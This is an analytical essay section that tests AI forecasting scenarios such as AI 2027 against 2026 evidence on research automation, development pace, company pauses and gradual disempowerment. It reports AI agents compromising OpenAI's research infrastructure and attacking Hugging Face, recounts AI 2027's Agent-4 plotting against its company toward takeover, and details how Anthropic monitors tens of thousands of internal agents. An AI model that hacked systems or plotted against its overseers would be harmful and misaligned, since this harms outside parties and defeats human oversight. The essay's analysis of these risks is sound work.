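The agents' research was much worse than their engineering. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper scored 2 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents began with hypotheses similar to the human authors', but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

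The agents also asked AI reviewers for criticism. In 15 rounds, their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a better design. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the same problems appeared.

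This supports *AI 2027*'s assumption that AI becomes good at coding before it acquires research taste, but it may also suggest how AI could acquire that taste. If AI reviewers can recognise good research before AI can produce it, a company could train its models to do research that the reviewers rate highly. Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewers had this ability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right about them.

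Anthropic's self-reported evidence is more favourable. Cunningham and colleagues describe a comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. This does not necessarily conflict with the failed papers, since choosing well at one point in a project is easier than noticing after several days that the whole approach is wrong.

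Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest models. They also acknowledge that companies might speed up AI research without automating open-ended projects, if most progress comes from improving measurable scores.

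### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research productivity by 9 per cent, against the 15 per cent needed for acceleration to sustain itself. The threshold follows from two observations:

- Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling the effort eventually doubles efficiency.
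- Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

Acceleration therefore sustains itself only if 4.5 extra points are enough to double research effort, which requires a gain of about 15 per cent per point. At 9 per cent per point, 4.5 points raise research effort by only about half.

The 9 per cent comes from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025, and

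4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09.

If the true gain was only twofold, each point added about 4 per cent. The staff would have needed about a ninefold gain to reach the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times for all the methods that go into a model. With that estimate and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent. The fourfold gain would then be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but the twofold gain would still fall short. Their conclusion that no such acceleration has begun is therefore plausible but depends on two poorly measured numbers.

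They expect the effect of each point to grow. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had increased a hundredfold in six months. The share must have started below 1 per cent, so the increase is better evidence of how recently OpenAI began to rely on agents than of how much the agents contribute.

### What 65 per cent of the scenario's pace means

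In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 on the AI Futures Project's blog and judged that events were moving at about 65 per cent of the story's pace. A later estimate was nearer 75 per cent, and the group's August update gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent.

These percentages compare how long progress takes in the story and in reality. If a measure of progress takes eight months to reach some level in the story and twelve months in reality, real progress is at about 67 per cent of the story's pace. A pace of 65 per cent does not mean that 65 per cent of the predictions were right, or that the speed-up in AI research was 65 per cent of the predicted one.

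The AI Futures Project calculated that automated coding would arrive in 2028 if progress continued at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and sooner if progress were faster. Multiplying the 18 months from publication to October 2026 by the pace gives the number of months into the scenario that the world had reached.

| Pace | Superhuman coder arrives | Point in the story reached by October 2026 |
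|---|---|---|
| 65 per cent | March 2028 | March 2026 |
| 75 per cent | October 2027 | May 2026 |
| 90 per cent | May 2027 | August 2026 |

At any of these paces, the multiplier in October 2026 should have been between 1.5 and 2, which is compatible with what Anthropic reported.

The projected dates are less reliable than the grades. They assume that real progress will continue at the same fraction of the scenario's pace after the end of 2026, when that pace starts to depend on AI speeding up research. If AI speeds up research less than the scenario assumes, progress will fall further behind during the period the projection covers. The grades are also a self-assessment, and its results depend on which predictions were counted and how each was weighted.

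### Pauses and the assumption of a race

Cotra assumed that companies would race to build the most powerful AI they could. In *AI 2027*'s race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 despite signs that it is plotting against the company. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training, which disproves the strongest version of the assumption, that no developer would stop for safety reasons.

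OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure in the same incident as their attack on the AI company Hugging Face. On 20 July it temporarily shut down part of its training system, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it further restricted its Astra model after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

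OpenAI also reported that in the week after the August restrictions, training work on Astra-class models, its most dangerous, used 59.2 per cent less computing power, while work on other models used 17.2 per cent more. The increase made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the training compute, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

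A pause of this kind would do little to prevent the takeover in *AI 2027*, where the danger comes from the company's research as a whole. Researchers would lose the help of their best model, but they could use the spare compute to improve methods that later make Astra's successors more capable. *AI 2040*'s restrictions are harder to get around because they cover all of a company's compute. OpenAI stopped after an attack on an outside company, whereas OpenBrain has only circumstantial evidence of a plot. OpenAI's pause is therefore a poor guide to how a company would respond to a warning it could explain away.

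OpenAI paused again in September. By then its chief scientist had called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also urged a slower pace but disagreed about how to achieve it. President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules. The companies' leaders were therefore more willing to slow down than in most of the scenarios, but they had no agreement to stop a rival from using a slowdown to catch up.

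### Evidence on gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues give no dates or growth rates to test. They describe what happens once AI can replace people in most work, so earlier evidence can show only whether the process might be starting. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. If by productivity they meant output per worker, these forecasts imply that their firms would need about 0.6 per cent fewer workers.

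Changes this small are far from mass replacement. They support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that new technology spreads slowly, but they are also consistent with the view of Kulveit and colleagues, who expect people to lose little influence while companies still depend on them. The survey also covers only the economy. A government might come to rely on AI to make decisions, or people might rely on it to form their opinions, without any effect on employment.

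The process may appear earlier at AI companies, because they delegate more. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automatic monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of them. Anthropic's staff have handed over much of the work and the checking. These figures do not show that staff have lost influence over the company's decisions. Showing that would require evidence that they could no longer understand or overrule what the agents did.

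Cunningham and colleagues also report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Jedlička predicted that people would resist AI before it replaced them. The cancellations show that local resistance can still stop construction, though neighbours may object more to a data centre's noise or electricity use than to AI.
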